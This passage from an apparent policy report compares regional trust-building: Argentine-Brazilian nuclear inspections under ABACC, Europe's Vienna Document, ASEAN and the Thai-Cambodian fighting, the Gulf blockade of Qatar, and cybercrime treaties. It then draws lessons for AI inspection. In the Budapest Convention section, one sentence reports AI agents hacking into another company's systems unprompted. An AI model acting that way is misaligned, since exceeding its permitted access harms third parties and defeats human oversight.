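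These visits look like the costly signals in Kydd's theory, because a government hiding a bomb programme would have been reluctant to open such places. But the signals were incomplete, because Brazil's armed forces had prepared a nuclear test site at Cachimbo, in the Amazon. This became public in late 1986, and the government kept denying it until 1990. Spektor found that the Argentines knew about the site and decided not to let it stop the talks.

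Until 1989, the two countries' joint documents repeatedly mentioned confidence but never inspection or control. Carasales explains that formal checks came once it was clear that the visits had not satisfied other countries. In September 1990 Brazil's new president, Fernando Collor, threw a spadeful of lime onto the test site to show that the project had ended. Two months later he and Argentina's president, Carlos Menem, announced a common system of accounting for nuclear material. Their treaty of July 1991 banned nuclear weapons and "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which use the same technology. It also set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to run the accounting system.

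#### How each country checks the other

At first, the technical negotiators expected each country's nuclear energy commission to inspect the other country directly. Officials then realised that any irregularity an inspector found could cause a quarrel between the two governments. Carasales writes that inspection by the former rival alone "was too much" for either side to accept. Under a joint agency, the inspectors answered to both governments.

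The method resembles an audit. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of uranium, receives 40 and ships out 30. Inspectors should find 110 kilograms, and if they find less, the operator has to explain the difference. They check the operator's records, weigh and measure the material, take samples, and use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits.

Through ABACC, their joint agency, Brazilians inspect Argentina's nuclear plants and Argentines inspect Brazil's. Marco Marzo, then one of ABACC's Brazilian officers, described the mid-1990s routine in detail in *Afternoon Session*, a transcript from the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group. A team usually paired an expert in nuclear accounting with someone who worked in the same kind of plant and could notice a change in its design. Each country's laboratories analysed the samples taken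 in the other. One Brazilian and one Argentine held each senior post at the agency, and the top job alternated between the two nationalities every year.

ABACC also made surprise visits to a Brazilian enrichment plant on a naval base. An Argentine officer planned them and kept the date from Brazilian colleagues, including Marzo. The Argentine inspectors needed no visa, and the operator could delay them at the gate for at most two hours.

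An operator once refused to give ABACC's inspectors some information. ABACC's secretary faxed the four members of its governing commission, and one of them told the foreign minister of the operator's country, who told the president. The president ordered the operator to cooperate, and ABACC had the information within a week. Marzo said that the IAEA would have had to take such a problem to its board, which might not meet for three months. He was praising his own employer, but the comparison is plausible, since ABACC involved only two governments and each had a senior diplomat on the commission.

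The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) has kept its inspections going for three decades. *30 years of ABACC* (Marzo, Maceiras et al., 2021) counts more than 3,200 inspections in that time, including 114 in 2020 despite the pandemic, and lists 75 facilities and other sites. ABACC had 98 inspectors in 2025. It has been fairly cheap, with a budget of about $3.5 million in the mid-1990s, not counting inspectors' salaries. The US Department of Energy helped train inspectors and gave $400,000 for surveillance equipment.

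#### Tlatelolco and the IAEA

The Treaty of Tlatelolco, opened for signature in 1967, was meant to make all of Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone, but for more than two decades it did not cover the countries that mattered most. Argentina had signed but not ratified it, Brazil and Chile had ratified it on conditions that kept it from applying to them, and Cuba had not signed. About half of the region's territory and population remained outside the treaty.

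Argentina and Brazil settled matters between themselves before joining the regional treaty, so the treaty didn't bring them together. They and Chile first secured amendments to its inspection rules, which they considered too intrusive. The three countries also thought the treaty's own agency lacked the staff and equipment for special inspections and the IAEA was far better qualified. The treaty took effect for all three in 1994, and Cuba completed the zone by joining in 2002.

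The IAEA was also necessary because some Americans and Western Europeans had feared that Argentina and Brazil would build a bomb together, and a two-country inspectorate could do little to reassure them. As Carasales observes, its inspections might be superficial or even hide collusion against a third country. So in December 1991 the two governments, ABACC and the IAEA signed an agreement that put all nuclear material in both countries, military as well as civilian, under inspection by both agencies.

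The IAEA had to reach its own conclusions without needlessly repeating ABACC's work, and Marzo said these two aims conflicted. Five or six inspectors might crowd into a tiny laboratory holding a few kilograms of uranium. IAEA inspectors insisted on bringing their own measuring instruments from Vienna, and borrowed ABACC's when theirs broke. The agencies have since agreed on about forty sets of common procedures for sharing equipment.

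Inspectors' access has limits. When Brazil opened an industrial enrichment plant in 2004, it let inspectors in but hid the centrifuges, citing industrial espionage. Brazil and Argentina have also resisted the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA wider access. Spektor concludes that their institutions have managed mutual suspicion without ending it. According to a leaked American cable, Argentine officials discussed in 2009 how they would respond if Brazil left ABACC, and their idea was to demonstrate Argentina's nuclear skill without making a bomb, perhaps by building a nuclear-powered icebreaker.

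#### Why they cooperated

Culture is a weak explanation for the change. Argentina and Brazil are both mostly Catholic, speak closely related languages and have similar colonial histories, but all of this was also true during their long rivalry, so it can't by itself explain why relations improved around 1980. Shared culture may still have made cooperation easier once the governments wanted it. But the contacts that Spektor emphasises were professional. Nuclear scientists from both countries had trained together in Europe and the United States, met at conferences, and never seriously thought that the other side wanted a bomb.

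Many accounts credit the return of democracy, in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, for the two countries' nuclear cooperation. However, *An international history of the Brazilian-Argentine rapprochement* (Coutto, 2014) traces the efforts back to the 1960s, and military governments signed the agreements of 1979 and 1980. Still, elected presidents opened the secret nuclear plants, and Brazil's President Sarney put off a formal inspection system because the armed forces resisted it. Democracy therefore seems to better explain how far the cooperation went than why it began.

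Economic crisis made expensive nuclear programmes hard to justify, especially when the main argument for spending was that the neighbour was spending too. This helps explain why both programmes slowed down, but it explains the inspections less well, because a government short of money can cut a programme without inviting foreigners to inspect it.

Outside pressure is the most disputed cause. In 1977 the United States persuaded West Germany to withhold sensitive technology from Brazil, and Argentina had its own dispute with Washington over a reactor. Spektor argues that the two countries cooperated largely to resist such demands and shield themselves from the global rules. Carasales says foreign pressure had some influence but was not decisive. As a serving diplomat, he had reason to stress his country's free choice, though he admits that Menem wanted close relations with the United States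 and knew these steps would please it. The Stimson Center's *Nuclear Illusions* adds that export restrictions made the programmes more expensive but also fed nationalist resentment, while the prospect of investment and advanced technology gave reformers an argument for change.

Outside pressure probably mattered most at the end. The presidents were satisfied with visits, but they accepted formal inspections when the rest of the world wanted more. A region might likewise set up its own AI inspectorate mainly to keep foreign inspectors out, and then find that nobody outside the region believes its reports.

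It is also unclear how much hostility Argentina and Brazil had to overcome. Americas Quarterly's *The Long View* (2015) describes a 1982 American intelligence estimate that warned that a nuclear device in one country would upset security relationships across the region. Some scholars think each country was developing nuclear technology as insurance against the other. But the University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012), which questioned former officials from both sides, found that the rivalry was political and had never become nuclear. If that is right, this was a fairly easy case, yet bringing the whole system into force still took from 1980 to 1994.

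### Europe from Helsinki to the Vienna Document

The governments that met in Helsinki in 1975 had much more to fear from each other. Huge NATO and Soviet-led Warsaw Pact armies faced each other across Germany, and either side could have used a large exercise as cover for an attack. Even an innocent exercise could cause alarm. NATO's Able Archer exercise in 1983 worried some Soviet officials, though historians disagree about how much.

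In the Helsinki Final Act, 35 states, including the United States and Canada, agreed to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops. Inviting observers was voluntary. In Stockholm in 1986, they extended the notice to 42 days and lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. They also gave each other a right of inspection. Each state had to accept up to three inspections a year and admit the inspectors within 36 hours of a request. American officers carried out the first inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

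The Vienna Document of 1990 added a yearly exchange of data on forces and budgets, with visits to verify it. Governments revised the document several times and lowered the threshold for notice to 9,000 troops. They never created an agency like ABACC, so each state sends its own officers. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which oversees the document, has since adopted confidence-building measures for cyberspace.

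Shared culture can't explain much of the cooperation between the two Cold War blocs. They had a common European history, but East and West Germany also shared a language and were still on opposite sides. The governments shared a fear of a war that would have destroyed them all. Neutral countries such as Finland, Austria and Switzerland helped broker compromises, and both superpowers participated fully.

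The effect of the measures is harder to judge. The Soviet Union accepted compulsory inspections only after Gorbachev came to power, when relations were already improving, so better relations may explain both the inspections and the calm that followed. But the inspections gave each side evidence of the other's intentions while both still had large armies in the field.

The system weakened when relations between Russia and the West worsened again. The Vienna Document exempts exercises from its 42-day notice rule if the troops involved get no advance warning, and Russia held several very large exercises of this kind. For its 2017 Zapad exercise with Belarus, Russia declared 12,700 troops, just under the 13,000 at which it would have had to invite observers. NATO officials believed the true number was far higher.

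In February 2022, Ukraine used the Vienna Document's procedure for unusual military activities to ask Russia about its forces on the Ukrainian border. Russia did not explain them or attend the meeting that Ukraine then requested, and it invaded within days. Russia has since stopped supplying the yearly military data the document requires.

Notice and inspection can reassure a government whose rival doesn't want war, but they can't restrain a rival that does. Russia's silence was still a warning. The old thresholds would also miss much of the military use of AI, because they are based on numbers of soldiers and tanks, and a small unit could operate a large swarm of autonomous drones.

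### ASEAN and the Thai–Cambodian border

Five states founded ASEAN in 1967, a year after Indonesia ended an armed campaign against Malaysia. They had few cultural ties but shared a fear of communist insurgency and of domination by larger powers. In a 1976 treaty, ASEAN's members renounced the use of force against each other and promised not to interfere in each other's internal affairs. ASEAN makes decisions by consensus. The treaty provides for a council of ministers to help with disputes, but no government has ever used it.

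Supporters of ASEAN point out that its founding members have not fought a war with each other since creating it. That is a considerable achievement in a region with many disputed borders, and it fits Haftel's finding that regular meetings of senior officials help. It also shows that a group can avoid war for decades without much cultural similarity. But ASEAN decides by consensus, so each party to a dispute can veto its response. When Thailand clashed with Cambodia, a member since 1999, over the temple of Preah Vihear in 2011, ASEAN's foreign ministers backed a plan for Indonesian observers, but the observers never deployed.

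Thailand and Cambodia fought again in 2025, in July and then more heavily in December. More than 100 people died, according to *Asean monitors* (Beltran, 2026). The two countries are among the most similar in a diverse region. Both are overwhelmingly Theravada Buddhist, and their court traditions, dance and scripts have common roots. Some of the disputed land surrounds ancient Khmer temples that both peoples value, so their shared heritage gave them something to quarrel over, as pisco did for Peru and Chile.

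#### Who stopped the fighting

Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN in 2025, hosted the talks that produced the July ceasefire between Thailand and Cambodia. President Trump had threatened to suspend trade negotiations with both countries unless they stopped fighting. In October he attended the signing of a peace declaration in Kuala Lumpur, but Thailand soon suspended the declaration after a landmine injured its soldiers. The two countries agreed on a second ceasefire on 27 December through their own joint border committee.

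It is impossible to say what ASEAN would have achieved without American pressure. Malaysia provided a host both sides accepted, while the United States could penalize them if they refused. Cambodia still valued the American role a year later. In November 2026 its prime minister said Trump was willing to keep supporting a peaceful settlement (The Star, *Cambodian PM Manet shares Trump’s pledge for continued US support*, 2026).

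This time ASEAN did send observers. In June 2026, a 13-member team visited the Thai side of the border, where officials showed them evidence of Cambodian rocket fire and landmines. On the Cambodian side, observers saw temple damage that Cambodia blamed on Thai forces. The observers cannot enforce anything, and analysts Beltran consulted worried that both governments would use them for propaganda.

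The ASEAN observers' presence may still be useful. In September, they attended a meeting of the secretariats of the Cambodian and Thai armies' regional border committee, according to *Cambodia, Thailand RBC Secretariats Hold Informal Meeting at Choam–Sa Ngam Border* (2026), from Cambodia's state news agency, AKP. But the observers have not resolved the underlying complaints. In October, Cambodia said that Thai trenches, barbed wire and shipping containers were keeping 357 families from their homes in one border area, according to AKP's *AOT-KH Visits An Ses Border Area to Observe Post-Ceasefire Situation* (2026).

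The commission responsible for marking the Thai-Cambodian land border has stalled. In AKP's *Cambodia Urges Thailand to Resume Joint Border Demarcation Work Through JBC Mechanism* (2026), Cambodian officials blame repeated Thai postponements. A Thai newspaper analysis, Bangkokbiznews's *'เจบีซี' ติดหล่ม* (2026), instead attributes the delay to Cambodia's campaign against Thailand abroad.

The sea border has gone better, and Cambodia and Thailand are using a global procedure to settle it. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a panel of conciliators hears both sides and recommends a settlement, which neither has to accept. Xinhua's *Cambodia, Thailand agree to UN commission site visit in maritime boundary talks* (2026) reported that in late November the governments agreed to let the panel visit the disputed area and set up a joint group of technical experts. They met in Malaysia,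 so the region hosted talks held under a UN procedure.

### The Gulf monarchies and the blockade of Qatar

Cultural ties have not been enough to create strong trust within the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC). Its six members, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman, are Arabic-speaking Muslim monarchies, and many families have relatives across the borders. They founded the council in 1981, soon after the Iranian revolution and the outbreak of the Iran–Iraq war had given them a common danger.

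In 2013 and 2014, Gulf states signed secret agreements not to interfere in each other's affairs or support groups such as the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement that Saudi Arabia and the UAE regard as a threat. The agreements had no independent monitor. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain accused Qatar of breaking its promises and withdrew their ambassadors for eight months in 2014.

The larger crisis began in May 2017, when hackers planted false remarks by Qatar's emir, including praise for Iran, on the website of Qatar's state news agency. Qatar quickly said the remarks were fake, but Saudi and Emirati media continued to report them. American officials later told the *Washington Post* that the UAE had arranged the hack, which the UAE denied. On 5 June Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain and Egypt cut relations with Qatar, and its Gulf neighbours closed their borders, ports and airspace to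 it.

The four countries made thirteen demands, including that Qatar shut down the television network Al Jazeera and close a Turkish military base. They also wanted monthly audits of Qatar's compliance for a year and further checks for more than a decade. Qatar refused. Unlike the inspections in South America and Europe, these checks would have applied only to Qatar, so it would have gained no information about its neighbours.

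The council had a procedure for settling disputes but did not use it. Kuwait mediated, with support from the United States, which had its largest Middle Eastern air base in Qatar. Türkiye sent troops and food, and Iran opened its airspace to Qatari planes, so the blockade pushed Qatar towards the countries its neighbours wanted it to avoid. The blockade ended in January 2021 at a summit in the Saudi town of Al-Ula, although Qatar had not met the main demands.

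A common language may even have made Qatar's quarrel with its neighbours worse. Al Jazeera's Arabic broadcasts could reach Saudi and Emirati citizens directly, and the Muslim Brotherhood appealed to a religious identity that crosses borders. This made Qatar's policies more threatening to its neighbours than the same policies would have been in a distant country with another language. The fake quotations also show that a shared language helps little if a government doesn't want to accept a correction. AI has made such forgeries much easier to produce.

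The GCC survived, and its members did not go to war with each other. The alliance may also help deter outside attackers, as Lee and colleagues argue, but it did not give its members enough confidence in one another to keep a simple promise of non-interference.

### Comparing the four cases

| | Argentina and Brazil | Europe | ASEAN | Gulf monarchies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural ties | Strong | Mixed, with opposed political systems | Weak overall, strong between Thailand and Cambodia | Very strong |
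| Shared threat | Foreign pressure on their nuclear programmes | Accidental or surprise war | Insurgency and domination by larger powers | Iran and regional war |
| Who checked | Joint agency and the IAEA | Officers from the other states | Observers without power to enforce | Nobody |
| Outside powers | Restricted technology, later helped to fund inspections | Superpowers took part | United States pressed for a ceasefire | United States backed mediation, Türkiye and Iran helped Qatar |
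| Result | Lasting inspections | Useful for decades, then decay | Long peace among founders, border war in 2025 | Blockade for three and a half years, then reconciliation |

Intrusive inspections do not require close cultural ties, since the Cold War blocs accepted them without such ties. Close ties also do not guarantee trust, since the Gulf monarchies had them and still fell out.

These four cases can't show how much difference culture makes on average. They differ in too many ways, including wealth, regime type and how dangerous the dispute was, and another four might give a different impression. The outcomes aren't strictly comparable either. Giving notice of a military exercise is probably easier than opening a secret uranium plant to outsiders, and stopping a war is probably harder than keeping a peace. Cultural ties could have helped in all four cases and still have mattered less than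 other factors.

### What made cooperation work, and whether AI could match it

Governments reached agreement more easily when they had first settled or set aside their worst dispute. Argentina and Brazil resolved their dispute over dams before they turned to nuclear reactors, and the Helsinki Final Act reassured the Soviet Union about Europe's postwar borders. Thailand and Cambodia, by contrast, still dispute their border. AI negotiators can partly meet this condition by setting disputes aside, as the United States and China did when they left chip exports out of their incident channel.

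Reciprocity also mattered. Argentina and Brazil each opened a secret plant to the other, and NATO and the Warsaw Pact both had military exercises to announce. Two countries with frontier AI developers could make a similar exchange, but a country without any has little to offer in return for access to another country's laboratory.

#### Facilities that inspectors can check

ABACC's inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing what remains at a plant. A similar check wouldn't reveal the theft of an AI model's weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. Inspectors could more easily count the chips in a large data centre, which is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity. But the same chips can run a hospital's records or a cyberattack, so inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing.

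AI developers would worry about inspectors learning their secrets, as Brazil did with its centrifuges. Brazil hid the machines but let inspectors measure the uranium that went in and came out. The AI equivalent would be a tool that confirms how much computing power a developer used without revealing the model. Surprise inspections and inspection teams from both countries would be easier to copy.

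#### A small number of actors

ABACC deals with two governments and fewer than a hundred sites. Marzo thought a nuclear programme would be hard to conceal because the few people with the necessary skills nearly all knew each other, and most of them worked with ABACC as advisers or inspectors. Frontier AI also involves a small group for now, since only a few companies can train the best models, but this is not true of the open models that follow some months later.

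AI companies are mostly private. When a nuclear operator refused to help ABACC, a president could order it to cooperate within days. A government could give an AI company such an order only if it had the legal power, and the company might challenge it in court. An inspectorate would therefore need laws requiring access before it could be effective.

#### Danger inside the region

Argentina and Brazil could solve their problem together because the nuclear plants in question were on their own territory. In Europe, the armies belonged to states that took part in the talks. ASEAN's members, by contrast, could inspect every data centre in Southeast Asia and still learn nothing about a model being trained in California or Hangzhou.

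Even a region that hosts foreign developers' data centres would need an outside body to vouch for its inspections, as the IAEA did for ABACC, and no global agency yet has the authority to inspect AI.

Hotlines and advance notice are much less demanding. Neighbouring armies could start by telling each other when they plan to test autonomous weapons near a shared border.

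## Regional and global treaties on cybercrime and cyber conflict

Cybercrime is a closer precedent for AI security than nuclear or conventional arms control. Inspectors can visit uranium plants and tanks, but hacking tools, like AI models, are software that people can copy in seconds and use from another continent. Governments have negotiated cybercrime treaties in three ways: a European organisation wrote one and opened it to other countries, the African Union wrote one for its own members, and the UN wrote one for all countries.

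### Three treaties

The Council of Europe began drafting its cybercrime treaty in 1997 and opened it for signature in Budapest in November 2001. The United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa helped negotiate the Budapest Convention, so it was never purely European. It needed only five ratifications, three of them from Council members, and took effect in July 2004. The Council of Europe's *Joining the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties. 45 are European (every Council member except Ireland), and the other 37 include Brazil, Nigeria, Japan and Tonga.

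The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001) requires each party to make it a crime to break into a computer, intercept private data, damage data or seriously disrupt a system. Parties must also criminalize fraud, forgery, child sexual abuse images and large-scale copyright infringement. Each party must give its police powers to secure electronic evidence of any crime, including crimes unrelated to hacking, and must help other parties that ask for such evidence.

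Diplo's *The Malabo Convention* (2024) traces the African treaty to a 2009 declaration. The African Union adopted the treaty in 2014, after consultations and an online petition against it. Mauritania's ratification in May 2023, the fifteenth, brought it into force the next month (Data Protection Africa, 2023). By 2026 only 20 of Africa's 55 states had ratified it, according to Youth Democracy Cohort (2026), which campaigns for more to do so. Digital Watch's *African Union adopts Malabo Convention* explains that members must criminalise cyber offences, help each other investigate, and set up data protection authorities. Having to set up these authorities may be one reason ratification has been slow.

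Russia proposed the UN treaty. The General Assembly voted in December 2019 to start negotiations, although the Lowy Institute notes that votes against and abstentions together outnumbered votes in favour. The Assembly adopted the text in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. By early December 2026, 96 countries had signed but only three had ratified, according to Propp's *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (2026). The signatories include Russia, China, Iran, North Korea, Britain and most of the European Union, but not the United States. Members would have duties much like Budapest's, including a 24-hour contact network. Global Issues' *Making the digital and physical world safer* (2024) calls it the first global treaty to specifically address sexual violence against children committed through digital technology.

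| | Budapest Convention | Malabo Convention | UN convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work began | 1997 | 2009 | 2019 |
| Text ready | 2001 | 2014 | 2024 |
| Ratifications needed | 5 | 15 | 40 |
| Took effect | July 2004 | June 2023 | Not yet |
| Time from start to effect | 7 years | 14 years | 7 years so far |
| Membership in late 2026 | 82 parties on every inhabited continent | 20 African parties | 3 ratifications, 96 signatories |

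The number of ratifications each treaty needed to enter into force explains part of the difference in speed. The Budapest Convention needed five and got the fifth about 28 months after it opened for signature. The UN treaty needs 40 and has three after 13 months, so governments are not ratifying it unusually slowly.

Malabo's delay is harder to excuse, because African governments took almost nine years to supply fifteen ratifications. Some governments that had not ratified Malabo did join the Budapest Convention, which has thirteen African members. Benin and Cameroon, for example, had acceded to Budapest by July 2024, when the African Union (2024) still listed them as having signed but not ratified Malabo. Budapest gives their police a way to request evidence from Europe and the United States, and the Council of Europe offers new members training. Malabo's text also aged during the wait,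 and Diallo argues in *Entry into Force of the Malabo Convention* that the African Union needs to keep updating it.

### How a request for evidence travels

Suppose an attacker uses a server rented in Germany to hack a hospital in Chile. The server's records may disappear within days, but a formal request for them can take months. The Budapest Convention addresses this delay by splitting the process into two requests.

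Chile's contact point first asks Germany's to preserve the records. In the request, Chile describes the suspected crime, identifies the data and promises to send a fuller request later. Germany then has the hosting company keep the data for at least 60 days. For hacking offences, Germany can't refuse on the ground that the act isn't a crime under German law. It can refuse if it considers the offence political, or if it thinks helping would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests.

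If the records show that the attacker reached the German server through a provider in Japan, Germany must quickly give Chile enough information to identify that provider. Chile can then send a request to Japan.

Preservation only stops the company from deleting the data. To see it, Chile has to send a formal request for legal assistance, which Germany handles under its own law and can refuse if the act would not be a crime there. The data stays preserved until Germany decides. In 2014 the convention's committee found that replies to such requests took between 6 and 24 months, according to *Cybercrime and Mutual Legal Assistance*, a summary by the law firm Nyman Gibson Miralis.

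Article 32 of the convention lets police obtain data stored in another member country without asking its government, if the data is public or if someone with legal authority over it agrees to hand it over. A protocol that opened for signature in 2022 also provides for direct orders to foreign companies to identify a customer. By mid-2026 about fifty countries had signed the protocol, but only a handful had ratified it.

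### Evidence that countries use the Budapest Convention

In November 2025, the Council of Europe's *Functioning of the 24/7 Network of contact points* (2025) reported that 81 parties had contact points, most of them in the police. When the network's managers tested it in June 2023, more than 90% of the parties replied within 24 hours and all of them within 30 hours, according to the Council of Europe's *2024 Meeting of the 24/7 Network of Contact Points* (2024). These response times are impressive for such a varied group, but they show only that the contact points answer messages.

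Real cases are better evidence of how countries cooperate on cybercrime. In May 2024 Spain asked the Philippines to identify customers in an investigation of online child sexual exploitation, and the Philippines supplied the information in time. According to the Council of Europe's *The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime* (2020), Bosnian prosecutors reported at least three cases in which they had used the Budapest Convention to preserve data abroad and two in which they had requested subscribers' details.

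The convention has also influenced countries that never joined. By December 2025, 134 states had updated their criminal law in line with it, up from 70 in 2013, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the Council of Europe, which wants more countries to join the treaty. The evidence consists of examples and counts of laws, with little information on how many attackers went to prison or whether attacks became rarer. The Council acknowledges that only a very small share of reported cybercrime leads to a court decision. It is therefore good evidence that distant countries cooperate under the treaty, but weak evidence that their cooperation has made anyone much safer.

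### What Budapest's origins cost it

India is the clearest example of a country deterred by the Budapest Convention's origins. According to EU Cyber Direct, it brought its laws largely into line with the convention but refused to join, partly because it had no role in drafting the text. It signed the UN treaty in September 2026. Most of ASEAN has made a similar choice. The Philippines is the only ASEAN member that belongs to the Budapest Convention, while nine of the eleven members have signed the UN treaty, according to *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, an entry in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. Signing commits a country to little until it ratifies, so this comparison overstates ASEAN's commitment to the UN treaty.

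The Budapest Convention is harder to join for countries outside the Council of Europe that took no part in drafting it, because they need an invitation, which any existing party can block. Once they join, they can help negotiate new protocols, but they have to accept the original text.

Russia is a weaker example, because it belonged to the Council of Europe at the time and took part in the drafting. It later objected that Article 32 violated national sovereignty. Alexander Seger, who used to run the convention's committee, replies in Just Security that Russia had accepted the same idea at a G8 meeting in Moscow in 1999. Seger believes that Russia wanted a treaty to help governments control information and had little interest in catching cybercriminals. He is not a neutral source, but Russia's proposals for the UN treaty support his view, since they included offences such as "extremism" and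 incitement to "subversive" activities.

China had no part in drafting the Budapest Convention and signed the UN treaty on the first day. Many developing countries have backed Russian and Chinese proposals for their own reasons. According to Lawfare, cybercrime imposes costs on them that they are poorly equipped to bear, and they want to correct imbalances in who profits from the internet. They were always likely to be reluctant to join a treaty written mainly by rich countries, whatever it contained.

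### Rights in the UN treaty

Human rights groups and technology companies opposed the UN treaty because they feared it would increase surveillance, as Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention* describes. Governments can use it to request electronic evidence of any crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years, and some governments punish critics that severely.

The Budapest Convention has a similar weakness on paper. It too covers electronic evidence of any crime, and Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* (2026) points out that it also requires members to be able to intercept internet traffic in real time. Both treaties let a country refuse a request it considers political. Seger adds that the UN text contains many safeguards, which Iran, with Russia's support, tried and failed to have voted out.

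The larger difference between the treaties is their membership. Both rely heavily on domestic law to protect rights, but the Budapest Convention's 45 European parties are also subject to the European Court of Human Rights, while the UN treaty's signatories include North Korea and Iran. Critics of the UN treaty therefore have a stronger case about who will use it than about its wording.

The first governments to ratify the UN treaty have also exempted themselves from parts of it. Qatar opted out of the articles on online child sexual abuse material, grooming and the sharing of intimate images without consent, saying they conflicted with Islamic law and national values. Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam all rejected the clause that would let another member take a dispute to the International Court of Justice. That is a real loss because binding rulings had the best record in the disputes that Hansen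 and colleagues studied.

A supplementary protocol may soon extend the treaty to more offences. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that China wants the protocol to ban the deliberate spreading of false information with AI. Russia's draft covers the criminal use of AI, extremism and "offenses involving historical content", and has a catch-all for other harmful acts. The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand first want to know what existing law does not cover. Governments also have not agreed on how far independent groups may take part in the treaty's meetings.

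### Warnings between governments

Criminal law is of limited use when a government is behind a cyberattack, or when a rival wrongly believes it is. The OSCE, whose 57 members include Russia, Ukraine and the United States, adopted eleven voluntary confidence-building measures for cyberspace in 2013 and added five more in 2016. Under these measures, governments name contact points, exchange information about their cyber policies and can ask for consultations if an incident might cause political or military tension.

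Like the Vienna Document, these measures did not restrain Russia. Seger lists Russian attacks that include the disruption of Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and those that preceded the invasion of 2022. There is no well-documented case of OSCE consultations calming a cyber crisis, although governments might keep a success secret.

ASEAN's arrangements are more technical. Its members' computer emergency response teams, which help organisations deal with attacks, have held joint drills since 2006. In 2024 ASEAN opened a regional team in Singapore to pass warnings and advice between the national teams, which still respond to incidents themselves. This approach suits ASEAN, which avoids interfering in its members' affairs, because members can share warnings about malicious software without accusing anyone.

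The public record of ASEAN's system consists mostly of drills and routine exchanges. The border fighting between Thailand and Cambodia in 2025 tested trust between two members, but the Singapore team had no visible role in ending it.

### Starting small and opening later

The history of the Budapest Convention supports starting with a limited group, as the Council of Europe has since done with its convention on AI. Budapest's first members had a working treaty within seven years, and the UN's negotiators later copied its main provisions on offences, investigative powers and cooperation. The Russian Embassy in Bangladesh likewise accepts that the UN treaty "reproduced or improved" Budapest's main norms. The UN talks also didn't draw countries away from Budapest. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists fourteen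 accessions between December 2023 and May 2026.

But the Budapest Convention's founders included the United States, home to many of the companies whose records investigators want, so they were not an ordinary regional group. The Malabo Convention is a fairer test of a treaty limited by geography, and it has done much worse.

Cultural ties don't explain who joined the Budapest Convention. Tonga, Senegal and Sri Lanka have little in common culturally, but each has laws that fit the treaty and a contact point the other members can call. Before the Council of Europe invites a country to join, it wants to see at least a draft law that would implement the convention. This gives existing members some reason to trust a newcomer's competence, even if they know little about its people.

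Opening the treaty brought in willing countries, but not Russia, which Seger calls the largest single source of cybercrime. Gangs in Russia can keep attacking hospitals in all 82 member countries. Russia has signed the UN treaty, but this may not change much. Russian officials are preparing a law to stop the country's internet companies from answering requests sent directly from abroad.

The Budapest Convention already covers deliberate misuse of AI fairly well, since someone who uses an AI agent to break into a hospital commits the same crime as someone who does it by hand. It covers loss of control poorly. Illegal access has to be intentional, so when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, there may have been no crime under the treaty. A company can be liable for poor supervision, but only if a person under its authority committed an offence. The ban on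 hacking tools covers programs designed or adapted mainly for crime, which a general-purpose model is not. A developer could therefore release a model capable of breaking into a hospital without breaching any duty under the convention.

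## What regional bodies have done about AI security

A law written for AI could impose the duty that the Budapest Convention lacks. Regional bodies have published a great deal about AI. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), the broadest survey of this work, covers 327 documents that four international forums issued between 2015 and 2024: 72 from APEC, 85 from ASEAN, 99 from the African Union and 71 from the G20, a group of major economies.

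A language model sorted passages from these documents into themes. The University of Cambridge researchers then checked the quotations by hand, refined the themes and mapped which forums had mentioned each theme at least eight times. The documents range from leaders' declarations to press releases, so the study covers the forums' statements about AI rather than their members' actions.

### Different rules for the same job

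Turobov and colleagues' main idea is "functional equivalence", meaning that different rules can do the same job. For example, international bodies favour different ways of dealing with bias, such as a bank's software turning down women more often than men. APEC favours regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test a system under a regulator's supervision before releasing it widely. ASEAN wants companies that use AI to build in safeguards. The African Union wants to narrow the underlying social gaps, and G20 ministers want training data from more languages and cultures. The researchers argue that diplomats should ask whether a partner's rules achieve the same result rather than whether they look the same.

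Turobov and colleagues write that a sandbox and a safety audit are equivalent if they lead to a safer system. This is a sensible way to compare rules, but it requires measuring results, and they don't measure whether either one makes systems safer. We know that speed cameras and roundabouts both reduce road deaths only because somebody counts the accidents.

Some of the study's examples also fit badly. On transparency, the study treats ASEAN's advice to tell people when AI affects a decision as equivalent to the African Union's wish for AI that suits African culture. A woman refused a bank loan would learn from the notice that AI affected the decision, but she would learn nothing about the decision from the software's cultural fit. The study also says ASEAN mandates disclosure, although the guide it quotes is voluntary.

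Accepting another region's methods is riskier for security than for bias. If one region's method for preventing biased lending fails, most of the victims live in that region. But suppose one region makes developers test whether their models can hack into networks, while another only gives them a checklist. An attacker will use a model from the region with the checklist, and the victims could be anywhere. Regions can safely accept each other's methods for dangerous models only if someone has tested the results.

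### Whether regional governance does better than global governance

The study's evidence under the heading "Regional governance outperforms universal frameworks" is that all four forums share ten priorities: digital transformation, the digital economy, "transformative AI", gender equality, policy development, education, international cooperation, work, climate and AI strategy. Security isn't among them, since "cybersecurity and security" reached the threshold of eight mentions in only three of the forums. ASEAN's documents mentioned it 20 times and regional cooperation 52 times. The African Union's mentioned AI risks 19 times and digital transformation 66 times.

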